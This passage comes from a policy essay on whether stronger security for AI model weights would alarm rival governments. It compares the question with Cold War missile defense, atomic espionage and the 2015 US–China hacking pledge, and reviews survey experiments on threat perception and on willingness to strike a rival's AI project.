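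According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary.

For now, the commitments support the claim that weight security is mainly about stopping criminals and insiders. But both companies associate their higher levels with AI that can do AI research, the development that MAIM's proponents fear most. A rival that noticed a company moving to SL4 could reasonably suspect that the company had such a model or would have one soon.

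### Work toward SL5

Most of the effort to make SL5 possible comes from the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025. That May, Thiergart (2025) described it in *Security* as a group of about 40 people who wanted to give American AI companies the option of using SL5 within three years. By March 2026, its technical track alone had about 100 people, including security engineers from the leading AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The target is now 2028 or 2029.

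The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, acknowledges on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice doesn't reach SL5. It thinks automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 security does if nothing changes.

The draft standard therefore starts with the measures that take longest. Secure buildings take years to construct, and chip designers have to add security features before a chip goes into production. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have these measures ready so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

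In the numerical model, a six-month switch would shorten the dangerous interval when A knows its access is about to end and can still act. It would also leave less time for diplomacy. During the years of preparation, a rival would see a company building the means to shut it out at short notice, without knowing whether the company would ever use them.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company approaching fully automated AI research. They expect the value of its best models to come increasingly from the research those models do inside the company, and less from customers. The SL5 network would have no outside connections and no publicly accessible systems, so the company couldn't sell ordinary online access to a model running there.

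This weakens the commercial explanation where it would be most useful. The weights would still be valuable property, but they wouldn't be a normal product. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a partial remedy in the form of SL5 facilities that run finished models, with one-way data links and tightly restricted software. Some customers might accept those limits, and a company could then say more convincingly that it was protecting a business.

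Governments are also becoming involved. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the threats to AI data centers and the gaps in their defenses. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the draft carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats hostile states and sophisticated insiders as the threats to plan for.

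### Whether a rival could tell the difference

A rival could see some preparations for SL5, because shielded buildings take a long time to construct and orders for special chips pass through many hands. But it couldn't see from outside how many people may access the weights or how tightly outgoing data is capped. Better security is also harder to judge from outside, since RAND's SL4 measures include treating the details of the security system as sensitive. Anthropic publishes its safety roadmaps with parts removed.

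A rival would learn something by trying to break in, but if its hackers failed, it still wouldn't know whether SL5 security or an alert employee had stopped them.

Auditors could help, and *AI Security Priorities* lists better auditing of AI companies among its ten most important areas. But an audit normally checks that security is good enough, whereas MAIM would require an inspector to certify that a hostile state could still get in. Any evidence for that would be very useful to a criminal.

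If a rival did learn a company's level, how much should it infer? SL3 would tell it little, like the tightened network security in the earlier example, because a company would probably adopt SL3 whatever its government intended. For SL5, suppose again that A sees a 30% chance that B is making a bid for dominance, and that B's leading company would adopt SL5 with 60% probability in that case and 10% otherwise. Seeing SL5 raises A's estimate to

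(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

SL5 would be much more alarming because few companies would otherwise adopt it. If it became common enough to raise the second figure to 30%, A's estimate would be about 46%. A company should therefore cause less alarm if it adopts SL5 early, along with its competitors and under a published standard, than if it does so suddenly and alone. The plan to keep SL5 in reserve until it becomes urgent has the drawback that adopting it suddenly would cause more alarm.

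### Whether private ownership reassures

This assumes that a rival government believes a company's interests differ from a state's. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, gives reasons to doubt that it will. Kot studies "dual-use distinguishability", which is how easily one state can tell another's civilian use of a technology from its military use. States prepare for the worst when they can't easily tell the difference.

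Other scholars mostly attribute the difficulty to the technology itself. Kot adds two features of the country that has it: how far private companies have to serve the state's aims, and how closely civilian and military industry are tied. A government can believe that a foreign company developed a technology for ordinary business and still expect that country's army to get it.

The evidence comes from American controls on exports to China. From the 1990s, US policy was to approve exports for civilian purposes and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's military. American officials found this distinction harder to maintain as Chinese companies, the state and the armed forces became harder to tell apart, so they moved toward restrictions on the whole country. In October 2022, the United States sharply limited exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to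 China. Officials said the target was military modernization, but some observers saw an attempt to hold back China's economy. One industry expert said that five years earlier such rules would have sounded like an act of war.

Private ownership did little to reassure Washington about Chinese technology companies, and Beijing could view American AI companies the same way. Governments have also justified missile defenses by pointing to minor threats, which gives Beijing another reason for skepticism. American companies are probably freer to refuse their government than Chinese ones are, which should help reassure Beijing. But Kot warns against drawing too sharp a contrast between a market economy in the United States and state capitalism in China.

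Strong weight security could blur the line between a private company and the state. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough for SL5 and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. They also mention encryption equipment certified by the National Security Agency, which only the government and its contractors can get. IFP presents SL5 as a national effort to protect America's economy and defense. A company that accepted this help would be harder to steal from, but it would also look more like part of the American state. On Kot's account, that makes its technology more threatening, even if the company only wanted to protect its property.

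This is much less of a problem at SL3, because companies can reach it with their own staff and commercial products. If commercial ownership reassures a rival at all, it should do so at that level.

Kot's thesis can't establish how a government would react to better security for model weights. It rests on one case, as Kot acknowledges, and it examines American views of China, so applying it to Chinese views of the United States is a guess. The United States also responded by restricting trade, which escalated the technological rivalry but is much milder than sabotaging a data center.

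## Historical cases: objections to missile defense and the theft of atomic secrets

A company that says it is guarding its weights against criminals is telling rival governments that its security is aimed at someone else. American officials have told Moscow something similar about missile defense since 1967, and declassified records show that it did little to reassure Moscow. The Soviet Union had earlier tried to reassure Washington, with no more success.

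### Kosygin defends a shield

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began deploying an ABM system around Moscow. Soviet officials regarded missile defense as moral and nuclear offense as immoral, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). The American military saw a potential threat to its power to retaliate and, as the title says, planned to destroy the sites with nuclear weapons. (SAC is the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.)

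Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, defended ABM systems on a visit to London in February 1967, when the British foreign secretary, George Brown, asked him to consider a mutual halt. According to an American official's notes on the British record of the talks, in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin scorned the American argument that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones and asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way to kill people. Anderson (1967), reporting from Moscow in *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*, wrote that Kosygin told reporters on the same trip that defenses which deter an attack don't cause arms races.

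In June, Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* (Read, 1967) collects their exchanges on missile defense. Kosygin said that offensive weapons, not ABM systems, were the root of the world's tensions. Over lunch, U.S. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed limiting both. That afternoon, Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had compared the costs of offensive weapons and ABM systems.

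They met again two days later. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Johnson asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin objected that the Americans seemed to want to discuss only defensive systems, which Johnson denied. Kosygin also said that discussing military budgets was academic while the United States was fighting in Vietnam.

The Foreign Service Journal (2020) recounts that Soviet leaders were baffled at Glassboro by the idea that limiting defenses could be good, and supposes that the Communist Party leadership had never heard the argument in detail. The notes from London make this hard to believe. Four months earlier, Kosygin had told the British that he fully understood the view that one side's defenses lead the other to develop new offensive weapons. He added that he didn't want to develop ABM systems because they were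 very expensive. After Glassboro, the Soviet ambassador in Washington indicated that his government had been debating the problem at length.

Kosygin may have sincerely believed that missile defense was moral while knowing that it would alarm the Americans, so his public statements were a poor guide to what his government expected. A rival has the same problem when an American AI company describes its own security, because the company could be sincere and still leave out what matters to the rival.

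### A shield against China

McNamara announced an American ABM system in San Francisco on September 18, 1967, in a speech that mostly argued against building one. In the opening, reprinted in *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), he described America's ability to retaliate, saying that 400 one-megaton weapons would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, and that the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons averaging more than a megaton each.

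McNamara then described the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). If the United States built a heavy shield, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out. The United States would respond in turn, and both would end up poorer and no safer. McNamara put the cost of a heavy shield at about $40 billion and said it wouldn't significantly improve American security (Gwertzman, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, 1967).

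He instead announced a "thin" $5 billion system to defend against China. Pentagon sources told Gwertzman that China might have 10 to 50 crude intercontinental missiles by the mid-1970s. These could kill 5 to 10 million Americans without a defense, but a defense might keep deaths below a million. No ABM system then under consideration could offer comparable protection against a full Soviet attack.

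The Chinese explanation convinced few people who looked at it closely. *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial, pointed out that McNamara had told senators in January that the decision could wait, and had since produced no new evidence about China. Meanwhile, political pressure for an answer to the Soviet system had grown. Burr (2000), in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, similarly concludes that McNamara named China to avoid provoking Moscow, while the small system offered the Joint Chiefs of Staff something they could later expand.

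America's allies worried too. The British defense minister, Denis Healey, objected privately that the system could worsen the Soviet-American arms race. McNamara replied that a system meant to defend against China wouldn't set off a new arms buildup. Dawn (2017), reprinting a dispatch from September 1967, reports that the Foreign Office feared "dangerous repercussions" and that people in London expected Soviet commanders to press for more arms.

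McNamara himself warned in the speech of pressure to turn the thin system into a heavy one aimed at the Soviet Union, and said the country must resist it. Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, predicted that the system would "be thick before long."

China was an awkward excuse because, as Burr notes, it was still far from having intercontinental missiles in January 1970. A bigger problem was that interceptors able to hit Chinese warheads might also hit Soviet ones. A panel of presidential science advisers had warned of this in 1965, adding that Moscow would want more missiles and better decoys in response.

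The excuse also risked offending China. Laurence Lynn, an aide to the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, warned in 1970 that "too much hammering on the Chinese threat" could undermine attempts to open a dialogue with Beijing. AI companies don't have this problem when they cite extortion gangs as the threat, since there are no diplomatic relations with the gangs to protect.

### The fifty-mile line

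Richard Nixon's administration inherited the system in 1969 and had to decide how much room to leave for expanding it. Kissinger (1969), in *Modified Sentinel System*, told Nixon that the revised plan had united two groups. One wanted to protect America's own missiles and bombers and thought a larger defense of cities would set off a costly arms race. The other saw the plan as a first step toward limiting the damage from a Soviet attack and expected to ask for city defenses later.

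The location of the radars mattered to both groups. Radars within 25 to 50 miles of cities could later guide the short-range interceptors needed for a city defense. If the radars were more than about 50 miles away, protecting cities would require paying for a new set. Kissinger warned that if the radars stayed close to cities, critics would scorn a promise not to expand the system.

Kissinger expected the Soviet government to judge the system more by what it learned about the equipment than by the official explanation. The new plan dropped the defenses of Alaska and Hawaii and the sites near New York, Chicago and Salt Lake City. Soviet analysts could see that it looked less like the beginning of a city defense, whatever the White House said. The memorandum also admits that the plan probably had no features meant only for China. A plan to protect American missiles and bombers would have looked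 nearly the same.

Nixon announced the plan nine days later. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 4 of the President of the United States* (1969), he said that the plan moved the sites away from major cities, and that a heavy city defense, even one that began thin, would be "more provocative" because it would make an American first strike more credible. He still listed China first among the threats.

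The Soviet government did worry that a thin missile defense might grow. When arms talks opened in Helsinki that November, the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, said a country facing even a thin area defense could feel that the defense might in time "evolve into a system facilitating a first strike." Burr thinks this may have been the Soviets' main worry.

So the Chinese explanation failed because a rival had to plan for what the equipment could become, almost regardless of whether American officials meant what they said. The second proposed difference is that AI weights are commercial property which criminals also want. This will reassure a rival only as much as the security measures themselves do, because the rival will ask what a company could do with its security system in three years' time.

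Some measures have a built-in limit, similar to the fifty-mile line. A cap on outgoing data, for instance, can't grow into a defense against sabotage. Network isolation has no such limit, and neither does the plan to construct SL5 buildings years before a company needs them. Like radars placed 30 miles from a city, those buildings may be there for good reasons, but they keep open the option of a broader defense.

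The commercial explanation is still much stronger than the Chinese one, for two reasons. First, criminals already attack companies every day, whereas in 1967 the Chinese missiles had only been forecast. Second, a stronger missile shield stops more of the rival's retaliation, but stronger protection against copying only stops thieves who are more skilled, unless it also keeps out saboteurs or removes the insurance a rival gets from being able to copy the weights.

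### North Korea, Iraq and Iran

By 2000 the United States was planning a national missile defense against small nuclear powers. Burr names North Korea and Iraq as the supposed threats, and reports that Moscow and Beijing worried that Washington would "break out" of a limited system and build a larger one. Some American critics suspected that the hidden purpose was to stop China's small missile force. That September, President Bill Clinton put off the decision to deploy, partly because of the Russian and Chinese concerns.

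China's objection was the easier one to understand. It then had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, and the first version of the American plan called for 100 interceptors. If the United States fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage

100 ÷ 4 = 25

missiles, which is more than China had. A shield sized for North Korea was therefore also roughly sized for China, even without any expansion. Russia, with thousands of warheads, had to worry mainly about what might come later.

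George W. Bush's administration gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and began installing interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004. In 2007 it proposed putting ten more in Poland, with a radar in the Czech Republic, to guard against Iran. Vladimir Putin offered the Americans the use of a radar that Russia rented in Azerbaijan, which was much closer to Iran. The offer was clever because it had some value if Iran was really the worry, and if the Americans turned it down, Russia could say that the planned system had never been about Iran.

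Barack Obama replaced the Polish and Czech plan with a different European system, still meant to defend against Iran. In Prague in 2009, he said that if the Iranian threat disappeared, so would the main reason for missile defense in Europe. After Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in 2015, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, reminded him of that statement. The United States answered that the agreement didn't cover Iran's missiles, and a site in Romania opened the following year.

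The American answer was correct but limited. Lesser threats rarely disappear completely, so a rival can't use their decline to predict when the defense will stop growing. Criminals certainly won't disappear, and a company could cite them to justify nearly any security budget. A rival would therefore learn very little from that justification about where the company will stop.

Chinese complaints about THAAD, an American missile defense battery sent to South Korea to counter North Korea, followed much the same pattern. American officials have more recently promoted Golden Dome, a far larger system.

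### How much the rivals reacted

Complaints are weak evidence that a measure is provocative, and some people have doubted that missile defense provoked much beyond complaints. Nixon told reporters that the Soviet Union opened the way to arms talks four days after the United States went ahead with its system in 1968. He also noted that Moscow had rejected the idea that its own system escalated the arms race. A RAND expert quoted in Time's *The Missing Card* thought the 1967 decision on missile defense was a sound diplomatic move because it gave the United States something to bargain with.

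The Soviet offer of talks counts against the simplest version of McNamara's theory, in which a shield leads directly to more missiles. But the Soviets may have hurried to negotiate because the shield alarmed them, and Semenov's remarks at Helsinki suggest that this was at least part of the reason. The ABM system was useful in bargaining because it was threatening, since the Soviets would have had little reason to make concessions to remove a harmless system.

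*The Wrong Race* made a different objection, arguing that the Soviets didn't need an American shield as a pretext if they wanted more missiles out of false hope or for domestic political reasons. It added that they could ignore the shield if they preferred an agreement, especially since they were building their own. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also doubted that anyone could confidently predict the Soviet response.

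Wohlstetter, whose work on surviving a first strike did much to shape nuclear strategy, made the best-known attack on the idea of an arms race spiral. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with the numbers later deployed. If each side had been overreacting to an exaggerated picture of the other, the forecasts should have been too high. Wohlstetter found that most were too low, and that American spending on strategic forces had been falling for years while the race was supposedly accelerating.

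The record after 1972 gives him some support. In June 1972, according to the National Security Archive, Kissinger told members of Congress that the ABM Treaty would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive systems. The United States had been putting several warheads on each missile, partly to get through Soviet defenses. It kept doing so after the treaty capped those defenses, and so did the Soviet Union. Burr concludes that the treaty prevented a race in defenses and "may have marginally reduced" the one in offensive weapons.

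Russia responded mildly at first to the end of the treaty. Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 the two countries agreed to cut their deployed warheads. Sixteen years later he unveiled a set of new nuclear weapons, including a glider designed to maneuver past interceptors, and presented them as Russia's answer to American missile defense. It is impossible to know whether he would have built them anyway. The Soviet Union had also reacted to Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, though historians disagree about how much difference the program made.

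None of these governments attacked another's missile defense sites. American plans to strike the Soviet sites were for a nuclear war that had already begun. The record shows at most that missile defense encouraged governments to build some additional weapons, often after a long delay and alongside several other motives. If weight security is less provocative than missile defense, its effect might be quite hard to detect, at least while the rival still feels protected by its nuclear forces.

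### What the ABM Treaty kept in view

The ABM Treaty addressed the problem of equipment that could be expanded into a larger defense. Its first article banned building a nationwide defense or laying the base for one. The treaty allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with no more than 100 launchers at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, limited where new early-warning radars could go, and prohibited upgrading air defenses to shoot down long-range missiles.

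Article XII protected each side's ability to check the other's compliance. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", mainly satellites, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The two nuclear rivals thus agreed that each benefited from letting the other see part of what it was doing.

Satellite monitoring of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked reasonably well. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that it was a violation. Six years was a long delay, but such a radar also took years to build and couldn't be moved.

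The treaty seems to offer only a limited precedent for keeping AI companies open to their rivals' intelligence agencies, which some supporters of mutual sabotage recommend. It protected monitoring only when carried out in line with international law, and it didn't require either country to change how it already built or assembled weapons. A submarine could stay under its roof during construction if that was the normal practice. Neither country promised to make its documents easier to steal, and both went on arresting each other's spies.

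A satellite photograph of a silo could also show an American analyst that the Soviet Union had a missile there without giving the United States a copy of the missile. A hacker who breaks into an AI company to find out how capable its newest model is may be able to steal the model. Article XII therefore supports an agreement not to camouflage data centers, or not to obstruct inspectors whom both sides have accepted, but not leaving the weights poorly guarded so that a rival can examine them. If anything, the Soviet-American experience suggests that a government can guard its secrets closely while letting a rival count its strategic weapons.

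Counting was possible because ABM sites had large radars and fixed launchers. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at the West Point military academy, AI will probably offer nothing as visible. The essay contrasts AI with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, when British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior Americans refused to believe the result until they saw further evidence. The essay predicts that nothing like those filters will detect the first superintelligence, which people may recognize only gradually.

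An AI agreement modeled on Article XII of the ABM Treaty would need on-site inspectors. Each government would also want to know what limit it was verifying, and AI does not yet have one comparable to the treaty's cap of 100 launchers.

### What Fuchs and Hall passed on

The bomb that left dust on those filters was nearly a copy of an American one. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including the core, the explosive lenses that squeezed it and the device that started the chain reaction. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he first approached the Soviets, had independently told them about implosion, the method this bomb used. A British court convicted Fuchs in 1950. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, because the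 evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that the government wanted to keep secret.

Hall, a teenager at the time, was acting on the insurance argument. He later explained that he had feared what an American monopoly on the bomb might lead to, particularly if another depression followed the war.

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union are fairly modest. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that it had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, so spying saved perhaps one or two years, or a little more. The American monopoly lasted four years, and would have lasted about six or seven without the spying.

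Part of the reason is that Fuchs and Hall couldn't supply uranium. The Soviet Union was very short of it in 1945 and had to find ore, build reactors and produce plutonium before it could use the American design. Chips would be the equivalent bottleneck for a country that stole an AI model. But Fuchs and Hall passed on know-how that others still had to turn into a bomb, whereas a government that already had the chips could run a stolen model within days. A theft of weights might therefore save a larger share of the development time than the atomic spies did.

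The bomb design that Fuchs and Hall passed to the Soviet Union eventually helped it build a nuclear deterrent. In 1949 the Soviet Union had almost no bombs and no reliable way to deliver one to an American city. Within about a decade it had both the bombs and the means to deliver them, which gave it the ability to retaliate that missile defense would later threaten.

The theft of atomic secrets complicates the first proposed difference, which is that weight security withholds a stolen gain while an ABM system disarms. If Los Alamos had been properly secured in 1944, the Soviet Union would have missed out on a gain, but it would also have spent a year or two longer without a nuclear deterrent. That would have been a real loss, even though the Soviet Union would not have lost any weapon it already had.

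Missile defense and security against theft still differ in timing, however. An ABM system reduces the value of weapons that a rival already has, but once the Soviet Union had the bomb, no improvement in security at Los Alamos could take it away. Similarly, weight security can only prevent future thefts, not recall copies already stolen.

The monopoly also didn't turn out quite as Hall feared. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, although its small stockpile and war-weary public may explain this as well as good intentions do. Some prominent Americans became more interested in attacking after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a public speech starting a war to compel peace, and Harry Truman's administration disowned the speech. Truman had already ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead that January,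 five months after the Soviet test.

These were reactions to the Soviet bomb, which spying had only sped up. Still, they show that theft can provoke the country that is ahead. If that country sees its advantage disappearing, it may race harder, as the United States did, or listen more closely to people who want to use the advantage while it lasts.

### Shutting out Britain

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 should have provoked rivals if tighter secrecy alone is enough to do so. It created a special category of secret information about atomic weapons, set penalties up to death for passing it on with intent to harm the United States, and stopped nearly all sharing with other countries. While Congress was considering the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which helped the supporters of strict controls.

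The strongest protest came from Britain. British scientists had done important early work on the bomb and had joined the project at Los Alamos. Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt had agreed in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war, but the agreement was so secret that most members of Congress didn't know the law violated it. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, appealed to Truman without success, and in January 1947 a small group of ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Congress amended the law in 1958 to allow close cooperation again.

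Britain reacted as the research on expectations would predict. It had been promised sharing, so it experienced the new secrecy as a loss rather than a missed opportunity. It responded by developing its own bomb, which is a form of racing, though a mild one between allies. Prestige and the fear that the United States might not always defend Europe also mattered, so ministers might have wanted a bomb even if the sharing had continued.

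The United States had made no such promise to the Soviet Union. Joseph Stalin put his bomb program on an emergency footing in August 1945, just after Hiroshima and a year before the Act, so the Act can't have caused that decision. At the United Nations in 1946, Soviet diplomats demanded a ban on atomic weapons and objected to an American plan that would let the United States keep its bombs until international controls were working. They objected mainly to the American monopoly. The secrecy that helped preserve it was a secondary grievance, and Soviet spies had already got around that secrecy.

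The nearest equivalent in AI would be a government cutting off allies who had expected to use its best models. Securing weights does not require this, because a company can sell access to a model or let an allied government test it without handing over the weights. The countries most likely to feel cheated would then still have what they were promised.

### The 2015 undertaking

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with such hacking in 2014 and was threatening sanctions at the time of the announcement. G20 leaders endorsed the same principle that November.

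The promise matters because a government that has publicly renounced a kind of theft can't easily call it a provocation when others improve their security against it. China has complained loudly about American missile defenses, which it never made a similar promise to accept. This is decent evidence that governments treat protecting trade secrets as ordinary behavior.

The agreement between the United States and China on hacking has two weaknesses. Security researchers saw Chinese hacking of American companies fall around the time of the agreement, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. A government can accept that companies may protect their secrets and still keep trying to steal them. The larger weakness is that the agreement covered only theft for commercial advantage, not spying for national security. A Chinese agency that copied an American model to help a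 Chinese company would clearly break the agreement, but one that copied it for the army, or to find out whether the United States was close to superintelligence, could say that it was doing what intelligence agencies have always done.

Frontier models have both commercial and military uses, and the military uses matter more as the models become more capable. The secrets in dispute in 2015 included designs for solar panels and nuclear plants. No government believed its survival depended on stealing them, so China's willingness to renounce such theft is weak evidence of how it would respond to losing access to a model it considered essential to its survival. The atomic bomb was that important, but Soviet spies succeeded in stealing its secrets, so nobody knows what Stalin would have done if they had failed.

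## Experiments and tabletop exercises on how defensive moves are read

History can't show how Stalin would have reacted if his spies had failed, but experimenters can randomly assign people to scenarios in which spying succeeds or fails and compare what they do. No known experiment does this for model weights. The closest ones test parts of the argument, such as whether people recognize that a rival may be acting out of fear and whether the prospect of a loss makes them take bigger risks.

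### Seeing a rival's point of view

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek report parallel survey experiments with members of the public in China and the United States. They looked for security dilemma thinking, such as overlooking how one's own defensive moves appear to the other side, and found evidence of it in both countries. They also tested whether taking the other country's perspective would soften people's reactions. It changed the policies people preferred, but often toward escalation. According to the summary on HKU's *Faculty members* page, perspective-taking can backfire when people feel that the other side threatens their identity or goals.

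Empathy reassures people only if the motives they imagine are reassuring. For example, if a Chinese official tried to imagine why an American AI company had just moved to SL5, the official might picture a manager who is worried about thieves, or one who is months from superintelligence and wants no interference.

In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) also warns that taking an adversary's perspective can make matters worse when people already feel threatened. Abbe adds that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, although American views may be becoming as negative.

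Other results are more hopeful. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* surveyed 6,292 people in three waves and found that prompting them to consider another country's view modestly raised support for international cooperation, but only among those with weak party loyalties. The questions were about agreements on climate change and nuclear nonproliferation, which probably feel less threatening than a rival's military moves. That caveat applies less to *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reanalyzed Chinese and American data to study the South China Sea dispute and found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation while nationalism increased it. Because the results are mixed, it would be unwise to count on empathy either to reduce support for escalation or to increase it.

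In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to think about four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma: the possibility of telling defensive weapons from offensive ones, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the dilemma affects both sides. None of these prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat. The first prompt tested, in general terms, the idea that weight security reassures rivals because they can see that it is defensive.

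The result suggests that an American company won't achieve much by explaining that its security is defensive. But reminding someone that defensive weapons exist is much weaker than showing them a measure that can't hurt them, so the result leaves open whether the design of the security could reassure a rival, as Kissinger hoped in 1969 that the location of radars would.

A rival also has to decide why the company wants the security. Abbe reviews research in which American observers tended to explain ambiguous behavior by a person's lasting character, while East Asian observers considered a wider range of circumstances. A Chinese analyst might therefore accept more readily than an American one that a company strengthened its security to guard against extortion gangs. Time pressure and fatigue make people settle on an explanation sooner and stop reconsidering it, which is another reason to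 adopt strong security before a crisis.

*The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in China and the United States in which imagining leading a powerful state made people see a neighbor acquiring nuclear weapons as more threatening. If governments think the same way, a stronger Chinese AI industry might not make Beijing more relaxed about American security measures.

### Losses and shifts in power

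The idea that people take more risks to avoid losses has an unusually clear experiment behind it. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600:

| How they described the choice | Certain option | Gamble | Share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| As lives saved | 200 people are saved | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, otherwise none | 28% |
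| As deaths | 400 people die | One-third chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 | 78% |

The options are identical in both rows, yet describing them as losses raised the share who gambled by 50 percentage points.

Politicians seem no better at resisting the effect of wording. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found that how the tasks were worded strongly affected the risks they would take.

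Deciding in a group doesn't help much either. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large experiments on whether groups correct errors that can make foreign policy more aggressive, including taking risks when facing losses and assuming that other people's actions are deliberate. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals, whether or not they had a hierarchy, and more diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. If the members of a committee see a failed theft as a loss, or assume that a company tightened its security with China in mind, discussion may not change their minds.

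These experiments support one step in the argument, that a sense of loss leads to risk-taking. They can't show whether a government would see a blocked theft as a loss, because the experimenter chose the wording.

The numerical model depended on another mechanism, the fear that a rising rival won't keep its promises once it is strong enough to break them. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) tested this in the laboratory. Conflict became much more frequent when power was shifting and players couldn't commit to a deal, while hiding information from them made no significant difference. This fits Delaney's judgment that the inability to commit contributes more to the risk of war over superintelligence than hidden information does. If the experimental result carries over to governments, outside evaluators who report what a company's models can do will help less than one might hope, unless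 someone also limits what the leader can do with its advantage.

Reassurance was difficult in the laboratory too. In another of Quek's experiments, players with strong resolve often paid a cost to demonstrate it, but their opponents didn't give way as the players expected. In a similar experiment on the security dilemma, Yoder and Haynes found less cooperation than their theoretical model predicted, and the success of reassurance depended heavily on initial trust. An AI company that spends money to show its security has limits may therefore convince mainly the people who already trusted it.

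### Asking people whether they would strike

A few very small surveys have asked people whether they would attack a rival's AI project. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a pilot survey of 42 people from the forum's Telegram channel. About half of them imagined being the American president. Advisers tell the president that a Chinese AI system has begun to improve itself rapidly, and that China will give it control of the military and other systems within days or weeks. China seems to be hiding its actions, no better intelligence will arrive in time, and the national security team unanimously recommends an immediate strike with all available capabilities.

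Of those who read this, 38% authorized the strike, which would be about eight of 21 people. With so few people, the true figure for similar readers could plausibly be between 20% and 60%. Most refused even though the scenario strongly favored attacking. But they had no milder option, such as covert sabotage, which more of them might have accepted.

*mikko's shortform*, on the same forum, reports two more surveys, of 39 and 40 people in the United States. In one, which used a similar scenario, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized the strike. Those percentages could come from groups of only ten people, so the exact size of the gap means little.

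In the pilot, people who read the scenario rated later cooperation between the two countries as more likely. They put the chance of mutual inspections of AI labs and data centers at 28%, against 23% for everyone else. In mikko's surveys, neither the crisis scenario nor a separate exercise about trust significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, which were already very favorable. On a seven-point scale, people gave an average of more than 6 to the statement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI. This is in slight tension with RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, which concludes that the public appears to regard winning the AI race as a top national priority. But people can want their country to lead without wanting anyone to have total control.

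Everyone who read the strike scenario was told that the project had been concealed, so the surveys can't show whether hiding or securing a project made anyone more willing to attack it. The respondents were also Americans answering questions about China, whereas the worry about American weight security is mostly about how China would react.

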